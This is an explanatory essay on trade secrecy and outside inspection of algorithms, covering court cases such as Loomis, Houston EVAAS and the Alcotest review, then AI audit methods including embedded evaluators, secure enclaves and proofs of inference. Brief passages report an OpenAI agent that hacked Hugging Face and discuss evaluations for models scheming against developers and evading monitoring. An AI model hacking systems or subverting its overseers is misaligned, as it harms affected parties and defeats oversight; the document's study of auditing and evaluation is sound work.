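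In *Beyond the "Black Box"* (2021), Tschider argues that AI algorithms are a natural fit for trade secrecy. Companies struggle to get other intellectual-property protection for them, and the algorithms are "secret by definition" because even their creators can't easily explain them. The first reason helps explain why companies rely on trade secrecy, but the second confuses information that is hard to interpret with information that is hard to obtain. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3, so they are not secret, even though nobody can easily explain them.

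A court can sometimes order a company to disclose a valid trade secret. In the EU, CK's case against the Austrian credit agency established that a court or authority must weigh the competing interests. US judges can order a company to show its secret to the other side under a protective order, which limits who sees the material and what they may do with it.

Making a secret public is harder to justify. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, notes that under a US Supreme Court ruling, the government owes a company compensation if it discloses to others a trade secret that the company gave it. He suggests that this might apply whenever a subpoena forces the owner of an algorithm to hand it over. The argument for compensation is weaker when a few experts read the material under a protective order, because the owner still has its secret afterwards.

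### A prison sentence and a risk score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The state also believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a program that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. It rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, partly because of these scores, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

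Loomis wanted to know how the program weighed the facts about him. Its developer, Northpointe, refused to say, calling the method a trade secret. He received bar charts of his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times the police had arrested him.

In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the judges decided that this was enough. Loomis could check the answers, dispute the scores with other evidence, and see everything that the sentencing judge had seen. They ruled that a COMPAS score must not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community, and that every report containing one must warn judges of four things:

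- Northpointe has kept the weighting of the factors secret.
- Nobody has validated the program on people in Wisconsin.
- Some studies suggest that it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Such programs need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

None of this helped Loomis, because the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. In *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*, Citron objected to relying on a score that defendants can't test or challenge. The list of answers supports her objection, because Loomis could have used it to tell whether the program had counted too many arrests, but not whether it gave arrests too much weight.

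Outsiders found the most serious suspected fault in COMPAS without seeing its formula. The ruling cites a study by the news organisation ProPublica of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk. Northpointe disputes the analysis. ProPublica needed only the scores and records of who had been charged again, but a single defendant does not have that data.

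The formula also would not have shown whether the score predicts reoffending in Wisconsin, because that depends on what happens to people there after they are scored. It would have had a narrower use for Loomis, who could have found out which facts had raised his score and argued about them.

### Teachers in Houston

From 2012, Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. EVAAS estimated how much more or less each teacher's students had progressed than predicted. The district announced a goal of dismissing 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to Courthouse News. Daniel Santos, one of the teachers who sued, had won teaching awards but still received an ineffective rating.

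The teachers wanted enough information to find errors in their scores. SAS refused to share its algorithms with them or with the district, so the district could not check the scores it was using to dismiss teachers.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas issued the first ruling in its federal circuit on using private algorithms to dismiss public school teachers. The judge let the teachers' claim proceed on the ground that they had no fair way to challenge a dismissal. He wrote that if a public agency makes such decisions with secret algorithms that deny people a fair process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy" (quoted in Ravitch, 2017, *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*). He did not suggest forcing SAS to disclose its program.

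The district then settled. The teachers' union, AFT, said the settlement in practice ended the use of such scores to dismiss teachers in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards. The district could no longer use the scores for their most important purpose, but SAS kept its program secret and nobody learned whether it contained mistakes. Barring the use of the score would not have shortened Loomis's sentence, since his judge had other reasons for it.

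### The breath tester in New Jersey

The fullest record of an inspection comes from New Jersey, where 20 drivers accused of drunk driving challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester made by Draeger. The state's supreme court appointed a retired judge to hear the evidence, and in February 2006 he ordered the state to hand over the machine's source code and other technical material. He also ordered the state to lend three machines to the defence and one to the state bar association (NJ Laws News' *Alcotest breath machine* (2008)).

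Draeger was not yet a party to the case and refused to release the code, so the experts could only test the machine on samples with a known amount of alcohol. The machine measured them accurately, and after four months of testimony the judge concluded in February 2007 that it was reliable, subject to some changes. Draeger joined the case the following month.

The New Jersey Supreme Court then ordered a second round of proceedings so that the defence could have the code examined. In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the court accepted that how a machine works may matter little if it keeps measuring known samples correctly, but it still wanted the code examined because the drivers' constitutional rights were at stake.

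The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Chun* (2007) set the terms for an independent review of Draeger's breath-test software. The defendants would propose an independent software company and pay for its work. If Draeger objected and the two sides could not agree on another company, the judge would choose one. The reviewers had 90 days to report to both sides, as well as to Draeger and the judge. They could consider only whether the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests.

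The Alcotest measures each breath twice, with infrared light and with a fuel cell that reacts to alcohol. A driver normally gives two breath samples, and a third if the first two disagree too much. The machine then reports the lowest acceptable reading, dropping the third decimal place. The table lists the main problems the experts and the court discussed. The third column is an inference from how the machine works.

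| Problem | How it came to light | Could tests have found it? | What the court did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some wrong results after a third sample | Draeger's own expert found it in the code | Yes, with suitable sets of three samples | Ordered a correction and had old results recalculated |
| The software's detection of serious errors was off | Review of the code | Only by making the machine fail | Ordered the state to turn it back on |
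| An upward adjustment for ageing fuel cells | Draeger's programmer revealed it | Perhaps, with an old fuel cell and the raw measurements | Accepted it, but required calibration twice a year instead of once |
| Later readings of a breath count more | Review of the code | Yes, with a sample whose strength changes | Accepted it |
| The state had doubled the permitted disagreement between samples | The judge dealt with it before the code review | Yes, from the machine's printed reports | Restored the narrower limit and excluded results outside it |

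Only the mistake with third samples could make the machine print a wrong result. Three samples produce six readings, but the programmer had reserved space for only four in one part of the calculation. As a result, the software lost the fuel-cell reading from the second sample. If that was the lowest of the six, the machine reported the next lowest instead.

Suppose that a driver's three samples gave these readings:

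| Sample | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.083 |

Samples 2 and 3 agree, so the correct result is 0.079, which the machine should truncate to 0.07. But it drops the 0.079 and reports 0.08, the legal limit in New Jersey. Under the narrower tolerance for disagreement between samples, perhaps one driver in twenty would need a third sample. The wider tolerance had partly hidden the mistake by making third samples rarer.

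The machine's printed report listed all six readings correctly. Once Draeger's programmer explained the error, anyone with the report and his formula could calculate the right result, so the court did not need to discard the old tests.

The tests with known samples could not have revealed how the machine averages its infrared readings. It takes a reading every quarter of a second, and each new one has the same weight as all the earlier ones together:

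new average = (old average + new reading) / 2

The ordinary average of readings of 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09 is 0.075, but this method gives 0.081. The two results match if every reading is the same, as with a steady sample of known strength. The court considered the method sound because the last part of a breath comes from deepest in the lungs and best reflects the alcohol in the blood.

The adjustment for ageing fuel cells shows the limits of reading code. If the machine detected that its fuel cell had weakened, it could raise the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between that reading and the infrared one. With an infrared reading of 0.090 and a fuel-cell reading of 0.082, the increase could be as much as 0.002. Neither of the independent experts who examined the code noticed this adjustment, which came to light only because Draeger's programmer revealed it.

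The adjustment undermined the claim, made by Draeger and repeated by the state's witnesses, that the machine took two independent measurements. The defence suspected that the software always raised the fuel-cell reading to match the infrared one. The court answered that in many of the machine's results the fuel-cell reading was higher than the infrared one, which would not happen if the software simply raised it to match.

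A defence expert also reported thousands of programming errors. Such lists are easy to compile by reading code, but the justices treated nearly all of the errors as matters of style because nobody had shown that they changed what the machine printed.

In 2018, the New Jersey Supreme Court adopted the finding that calibrating the state's machines without a thermometer traceable to a national standard undermined their reliability. The machines had passed the code review of 2007, but the reviewers could not have known from the code which thermometer a technician would use.

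### DNA programs

Forensic laboratories use software to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people. The software estimates how much more likely the sample would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if a stranger had. Laboratories can't check this estimate directly, because in a real case nobody knows who contributed.

New York City's medical examiner's office wrote a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool and kept the code secret. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the office to show the code to the defence in *United States v. Johnson* under a protective order. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes left part of the genetic data out of its calculation, and that users would not necessarily notice.

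A tester could also have found the omission by running the program on a sample and comparing the result with a calculation that used all the data. The tester would have needed a copy of the program and a sample that triggered the omission. Reading the code also showed exactly when the program left data out, so reviewers could look for affected cases.

The protective order kept the code from other defendants and the public. In 2017, ProPublica persuaded the judge to lift the order and published the code. By then the laboratory had switched to another program for new cases, but many people had already faced evidence from the old one.

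In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court applied the same reasoning to TrueAllele, a commercial program with about 170,000 lines of code. The defendant wanted his experts to examine the code before a judge decided whether the jury could hear the program's results. The company objected that the code was a trade secret and that published studies had already validated the program. The court ordered access under a protective order, partly because reviewers had found faults in other DNA programs, including New York's. It did not decide whether TrueAllele was reliable.

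### Inspection in the copyright suits

The faults in the Alcotest and in New York's program were in instructions that people had written, but an expert who read only OpenAI's source code would not see what its models had learned. Yoo similarly argues that reading a simpler algorithm's code shows whether race is an input but not whether other inputs stand in for it.

In the copyright suits against OpenAI, authors and newspapers have asked for training data and records of what ChatGPT wrote, as well as for code. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let the authors' representatives examine training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. Experts for *The New York Times* searched the data on virtual machines that OpenAI ran. That November, OpenAI's engineers erased the search results on one of the machines. They recovered much of the material but not the original file names and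 folders, so the newspaper's experts had to repeat a good deal of work. The newspaper's lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change the newspaper had requested.

The newspapers also wanted a sample of 20 million conversations from ChatGPT's logs, with users' identifying details removed. OpenAI, citing its users' privacy, offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' articles. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Conversations that don't reproduce any articles are relevant too, because they help show how people normally use ChatGPT, which matters for OpenAI's fair-use defence.

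A sample of logs can show how often ordinary users receive copied text, but not how much of an article the weights hold. Cooper and colleagues made that second kind of measurement for books, using token probabilities. A court that wants both measurements would need the logs and a way to obtain token probabilities from the versions of the model named in the suit.

### xAI and California's training-data law

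A protective order can't keep information secret when a law requires its publication. California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover at least 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, whether it includes copyrighted material and how the developer cleaned it.

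xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to speak, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. Its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to a passage in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The day after it sued, xAI published a short summary that it said revealed no secrets, and argued that the law would require more.

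In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while the case continued. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not said what was special about its own. xAI had not claimed that its datasets were unique, much larger than its competitors', or cleaned in a distinctive way, and it acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping data. The judge criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports.

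xAI did better on free speech. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win on this point, though he did not think it likely. He considered the summary to be probably commercial speech, which states may regulate more freely, because it helps people to compare products. He added that the evidence did not yet show whether California had asked for more than it needed.

xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The appeal concerns only whether to block the law for now. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. California replies that xAI has still not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. One of the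 judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end.

Hattingh notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already complied by publishing summaries. OpenAI's groups its data into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. A rival learns little from these categories, and so does a novelist who wants to know about one book. The companies' compliance weakens xAI's argument about high-level summaries but does not show that a more detailed list would be harmless.

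The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the law on the ground that large companies control most of what the public can learn about these systems. That is a reason to publish information that only the developer has, but it does not establish how detailed the summaries should be, which was the subject of Judge Forrest's question.

### Weighing secrecy against inspection

Companies fear losing the value of what they disclose, but letting a few experts inspect a model is much less risky than giving its weights to a competitor. Draeger kept New Jersey as a customer after independent reviewers examined its code, and the state later replaced its old breath testers with another Alcotest model. Secrecy can also lose a company customers, as the Houston case showed, because a public agency may have to stop using a product it cannot explain.

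Another common argument is that people who know how a system works will exploit it. This is a serious concern for fraud detectors, because criminals can change their behaviour to avoid being caught. The argument is less convincing in the court cases. COMPAS relies mostly on criminal history, which a defendant can't rewrite. A driver who knew that the Alcotest gives more weight to the end of a breath might try to stop early, but the machine accepts a sample only once the infrared reading has levelled off.

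Companies also worry that someone could steal the material from the experts, and such a theft would matter most for weights. Letting experts work on the owner's computers reduces this risk, but it also makes them depend on the company they are investigating, as the erased search results show.

Defendants argue that they can't contest evidence if they can't examine how a program produced it. The Alcotest and New York's DNA program support this argument, because people who reviewed the code found faults or omissions in both that earlier tests had missed. Loomis's case supports it less directly, because nobody has shown that the hidden formula contained a mistake. Critics also say that companies claim secrecy too broadly. xAI, for example, asked a court to protect secrets that its complaint had not described.

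A protective order addresses the fear of copying but leaves other affected people uninformed. One solution is to keep the code confidential but publish its faults. New Jersey's supreme court did something similar when it described the Alcotest's errors in a public judgment and attached a worksheet for correcting old results, so drivers could benefit from the review without seeing the code.

Closed hearings have the same weakness. In trade-secret litigation, EU law lets a judge restrict secret documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. Both sides can then argue about the secret, but this doesn't help a customer or defendant in a later case unless the judge also publishes the findings.

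Using neutral experts addresses the suspicion that a rival or hostile party will misuse the material, but the experts may still miss things, as the Alcotest's reviewers did. The court learned about the fuel-cell adjustment because Draeger's programmer also testified, and it could question him about it. A court examining an AI model has even more reason to question the developer's engineers, because it could learn so little from the code alone.

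Tschider proposes that developers deposit details of how they trained and built their systems for third parties to review, and that the public receive information about the system, with black-box testing as a check. This would protect the algorithm itself and suits questions about a system's general behaviour. It would not have revealed why the Alcotest gave wrong results, though the right tests could have shown that the results were wrong.

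Someone also has to pay the experts. A challenge to New Jersey's newer breath tester, the Alcotest 9510, began in 2023 after the state supreme court took up the case of a driver named Colleen Cunningham. The court suspended some drunk-driving cases that relied on the machine while a judge gathered evidence. According to the New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters* (2025), most of the motions that followed were about who would pay for the defence's experts and for transcripts. Cunningham was not poor enough to qualify for public funding, and the court refused to make the state pay for her experts, even though a ruling on the machine would have affected drivers across New Jersey. She withdrew the challenge after losing her last motion in August 2025. The court dismissed the case that December without deciding whether the machine was reliable, and let the suspended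 prosecutions resume.

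## Matching the form of access to the question

The Alcotest's code did not show its reviewers how technicians calibrated the machines. A language model's weights leave out even more, including how the developer trained the model, which versions the developer discarded, and whether customers are using this one. They also leave out the hidden prompts, filters and tools that surround the model in a finished product.

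Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model cannot check which model answered, at what numerical precision, with what hidden prompt or after how much reasoning. Evaluators who test a model just before release have a similar problem. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development.

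### What training history adds

A company can often get a convenient answer from a model without making it noticeably less accurate, either by editing the weights after training or by training many models and keeping one that gives that answer. Chou and colleagues, whose survey of disclosure rules appeared above, worked out what an auditor would need to detect each practice. Each row of the table adds to the material in the rows above it.

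| What the auditor receives | Edited weights | A model picked from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Not detected | Not detected |
| Black-box testing | Not detected | Not detected |
| Training data and code | Detected | Not detected |
| A plan registered before training | Detected | Detected |

An auditor can use the training data and code to reproduce the original model and so detect an edit. This won't reveal whether the company chose a convenient model to disclose, because the disclosed data and code do produce that model. To detect that choice, the auditor needs a plan that the company registered in advance, stating which models it would try and how it would choose between them.

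The table has no row for weights. A file of weights would contain the edited numbers, but nothing in it would mark them as edited. The auditor would have to repeat the training and compare the results, which is feasible for a credit model but not for a model like Kimi K3. The company must also have recorded the random choices made in training, since otherwise it could blame any difference on those choices. Chou and colleagues assume that companies describe their methods vaguely but don't lie outright, since lying could bring severe penalties.

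Picking a convenient model can change many decisions. In a set of home-equity credit applications, Chou and colleagues found that 12.8 percent of applicants would have received the opposite decision from at least one other model whose error was within 1 percent of the reference model's. On German credit data, the figure was 48.5 percent. When they also required the models to do well on four further measures, including equal treatment of different groups, the shares fell to 9.3 and 35.0 percent. The study shows that the usual checks would not catch lenders who picked a convenient model, but it does not show that lenders do so.

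None of the ten settings in the survey requires companies to register a plan. Registration would be a small burden for a one-off analysis, such as a DNA analysis used in court, and US drug trials already use it. A lender that keeps updating its model can't plan every change in advance, so Chou and colleagues recommend that companies keep dated versions. An examiner can then test a disputed decision on the model that made it, and the company can't prepare a more convenient model after the complaint arrives.

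### Structured access

There are many forms of access between a chat window and a copy of the weights. Structured access means controlled access, usually through an interface, that lets outsiders do more than ordinary customers can while protecting the model against theft and misuse. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager examined what researchers need from such interfaces. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites them in arguing that existing interfaces were too shallow and inflexible for much outside research.

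*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists what outside examiners may need access to, including automated sampling, fine-tuning, model internals, older models, and all the smaller models and software that make up the finished product. It also lists the base model, which is the version before the developer trains it to act as an assistant. A developer can offer the base model through an interface without handing over its weights.

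How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's adviser on telecommunications policy, suggests that inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether a system discriminates unlawfully. But an evaluator judging what a thief could do with a stolen model may need the same access the thief would have.

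Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it as separate matters. They then combine the first two into three levels, meant to clarify what the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models means by "appropriate" access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
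|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Partial access to internals | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

The levels give companies and evaluators a shared vocabulary, but they are based on the assumption that someone who needs more information also needs more access to the model. That is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, which Charnock and colleagues had in mind, but not for an auditor checking whether a company picked a convenient model. That auditor needs the training plan, data and code, and has little use for activations.

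*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a different scale, "AI Assurance Levels", for audits of a whole company. It calls for continuous audits and considers alternatives to having the audited company pay for them.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help attackers. Instead, the evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. There is a precedent in banking, where, as one comment sent to NTIA pointed out, the New York Federal Reserve places a team inside every major bank in the city.

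GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from a research organisation in AI governance, sets out the main decisions that such an arrangement requires. Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards from other industries. Together, they point to a procedure like this:

1. The company and the evaluators agree on the scope, the duration and what the evaluators may publish.
2. The company vets the evaluators and gives them accounts that expire automatically and open only the systems they need.
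3. The evaluators interview staff, read documents and run tests on the company's machines, and an audit trail records what they open.
4. The evaluators publish their findings and take urgent ones to someone who can act on them.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's specific safety claims and try to confirm or refute them. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), from the same company, names four claims that developers should be able to make about models that might work against them. The right-hand column below is an inference about what an evaluator would need to check each claim.

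| Claim | Material needed |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers | Training tasks and scoring rules |
| Tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so | The model, with deep access |
| The model never tried to do so while working inside the company | Logs of internal use |
| The company would notice such reasoning | The monitoring system, and permission to test it |

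A copy of the weights would help mainly with the second row. GovAI recommends that evaluators work continuously and publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. This would also let them examine a model while the company is still training it.

Under this arrangement, the evaluators must trust that the company has shown them the relevant systems, and the public must trust the evaluators. It mainly takes up staff time on both sides, and companies have often offered too little of it. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

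A company can also give narrower access than it promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, including METR, Apollo and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

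### Sending the code to the model

An evaluator who wants to study activations doesn't have to visit the company or receive its weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service for researchers in the United States, hosts large open-weight models and runs other people's experiments on them. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe the system, which works roughly as follows:

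1. The researcher writes a program on their own computer that states which activations to read or change.
2. The software NNsight turns the program into a list of operations, called an intervention graph, without running it.
3. The service runs the model and carries out the operations at the right layers.
4. The service sends back the values that the researcher asked to save.

Researchers share the service's processors and loaded models, so none of them has to pay to host a model with hundreds of billions of weights. They have to trust the operator to run the model it names. The operator also sees their code, which may not matter in open research but would in an audit.

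A developer could offer something similar for a closed model, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. The developer would need stricter limits on what leaves the server, because a program that can read the weights could also send them out. Limiting the volume of results would help. At 10 megabytes a day, copying gpt-oss-120b's 60.8 GiB file would take about 18 years. The same limit would let an auditor download the residual-stream activations for only about 48 tokens a day, but auditors rarely need to download activations, because they can train a probe on the server and download only its accuracy.

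Limiting how much data leaves doesn't protect everything, since Carlini and colleagues inferred the width and final layer of commercial models from ordinary-looking responses. The developer would also have to consider which small results are sensitive.

### Secure enclaves

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the computer's own operator. It could let a developer hide its weights from an auditor while the auditor hides the tests from the developer. An audit could proceed in these steps:

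1. The two sides agree on a program that loads the model, runs the tests and releases only certain results.
2. When the program starts, the hardware measures it and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip maker. This step is called attestation.
3. Both sides check that the measurement matches the program they agreed on.
4. The developer sends the weights and the auditor sends the tests, both encrypted, and only the enclave can decrypt them.
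5. The enclave runs the tests and releases the agreed results.

Confidential computing now usually adds little computing overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests the same models on the same machine with and without this protection. The table compares its results with those of *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) and *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025).

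| Set-up | Loss of throughput | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 229-billion-parameter model on four B200 processors, well configured | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 processors with unmodified software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight B200 processors | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Language models on H100 processors | 4–8% | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
| Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on ordinary processors | Under 10% | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
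| Several models taking turns on one H100 | 31–41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |

The last row converts the finding that throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher without the protection. The system has to encrypt and decrypt a model each time it loads one. An auditor who compares many versions of a model on one processor could face the same slowdown.

Everyone involved must trust the chip makers and the design of the enclave. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured speed and assumed the enclave was secure. All the parties also still have to be online at the same time, as Charnock and colleagues note.

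An attestation also shows only which program ran, not whether the program protects its secrets. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes a campaign that planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. A marketplace for AI models then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves. Auditors therefore need to read the program as well as check its measurement. Public logs of attestations would let them check what ran on a particular day if someone later contests a decision.

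### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust a chip maker. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. After the model answers a prompt, the company produces a proof that those weights give that answer to that prompt. Anyone with the commitment, prompt, answer and proof can then check the proof with a program, without seeing the weights.

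The checker doesn't repeat the whole calculation. It relies on random tests that a false result would almost certainly fail. Take the toy output matrix from the discussion of logits, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which turns the vector (2, 1) into the logits (2, 1, 3). The checker waits until the company has stated the logits and then picks three random numbers, say 5, 2 and 3. Multiplying the rows by these numbers and adding them up gives (8, 5). The two calculations

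8·2 + 5·1 = 21

5·2 + 2·1 + 3·3 = 21

agree, so the logits pass. If the company had claimed (2, 1, 4), the second line would give 24. The company can't prepare a false answer that fits, because it doesn't know the random numbers in advance. In a real proof the checker has no matrix, so the company must also prove the combined row (8, 5) against its commitment. For steps that aren't simple multiplication and addition, the proof shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

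These proofs used to be impractically slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows that later systems are much faster. Its figures come from a survey, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), and from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which also describes a rival system, Anthropic's FlashProve.

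| System | Size of model | Seconds per token | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 0.39 | Under 0.2 MB |
| Sable | 32 billion | 0.023 | About 141 MB |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 0.019 | About 5–8 MB |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | 0.009 | About 19 MB |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the systems used different hardware and prove different things. By default, FlashProve reads a passage of up to 1,024 tokens but checks only the next token. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including how the program chose among likely tokens and when it stopped.

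Proving an answer still takes far longer than producing it. Solberg reports that it takes 41 to 50 times as long, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. The cost may be acceptable for an audit. Sable proved a request of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving a model's answers to a test with 1,000 questions of that length would take one processor about 26 hours and cost $64. The examiner should choose the questions only after the company has published its commitment, so that the company can't train a model for the test and commit to that one.

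Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary arithmetic on graphics processors gives slightly different results from run to run. For Sable's 32-billion-parameter model, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3 percent of positions. An evaluator who tested the original would need to repeat at least some tests on the whole-number version. Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to avoid this problem by proving answers from a company's normal software, without revealing the model's weights, hidden prompts or hidden reasoning.

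A proof can also reveal too much. Sable's proofs expose pieces of the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open models, whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but it doesn't check the random choice of tokens, and a reply that a company has cut short still passes verification.

Proofs about training are much further from practical use. In the survey by Xia and colleagues, proving a single step of a light form of fine-tuning took two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours to prove. Even a valid proof of training shows only that the stated data and procedure could have produced the model. Chou and colleagues point out that the developer supplies the data and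 could have chosen them to get the result it wanted.

It takes less computation to prove how well a finished model does on inputs that an auditor chooses. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) does this, and the developer has to commit to the weights only once for any number of audits. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main calculations for one 512-token input would take about 131 seconds to prove.

Some checks are faster but less certain. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the company commit to all the model's intermediate values and then reveal only those along a path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove the same kind of calculation. Several companies can also run the same model and compare their answers, which works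 if at least one of them is honest.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a proof of inference could catch, for example, a reseller that secretly substitutes a cheaper model or an attacker who tampers with the reply. The proof does not show whether the committed model is safe or fair. The proof becomes useful to an auditor once someone has examined the model's weights, because it can then show that customers are getting the same ones.

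### Publication

Publishing the weights requires the least negotiation. The developer posts the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can download it and run whatever tests they like, without asking permission or revealing the tests. The measurements of memorised books in Llama 3.1 70B depended on this freedom.

Publication can't be undone, however, and it gives competitors everything in the model. It also doesn't prove that the developer's own service runs the published file, and it doesn't reveal the training data unless the developer publishes that too, as OLMo 2's developers did.

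Instead of the weights, a company can publish a cryptographic commitment to each dated version of its model. This would reveal nothing useful to a rival, but it would stop the company from quietly replacing a model that someone had complained about. In some settings, a company could also use a standard model that someone else has published. Chou and colleagues recommend models with few settings to adjust, because these leave less room to pick a convenient result.

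### Theft, test leaks and dependence

Giving evaluators deep access could create risks besides leaked weights. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a version of the model without refusals to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who studies a company's safety filters also learns how to get past them, and one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Vetting, limited accounts and non-disclosure agreements reduce these risks, but evaluators still remember what they learned. Proofs and well-designed enclaves avoid much of this problem because nobody outside sees the secrets, but they only work for questions that someone has written into a program.

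Developers can also learn from auditors' tests, which is why the European Commission can have logging switched off. An enclave could hide the tests altogether, and evaluators can keep some tests back for later versions of the model. The risk is harder to avoid with embedded evaluators, because they work alongside the people whose claims they are checking, who can infer what they suspect even from their questions.

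There are also few organisations with the skill to do this work, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators face political opposition, with critics attacking them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned about the dangers of AI. More evaluators would help only if the new ones were competent, which a test like AuditBench could check.

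The hardest problem is that nearly all current access is voluntary. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not hold equity in the company, but it still decides whom to admit. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Inspectors with a legal right of access, like the Commission's, do not need the company's permission, but they may still have to work on its machines.

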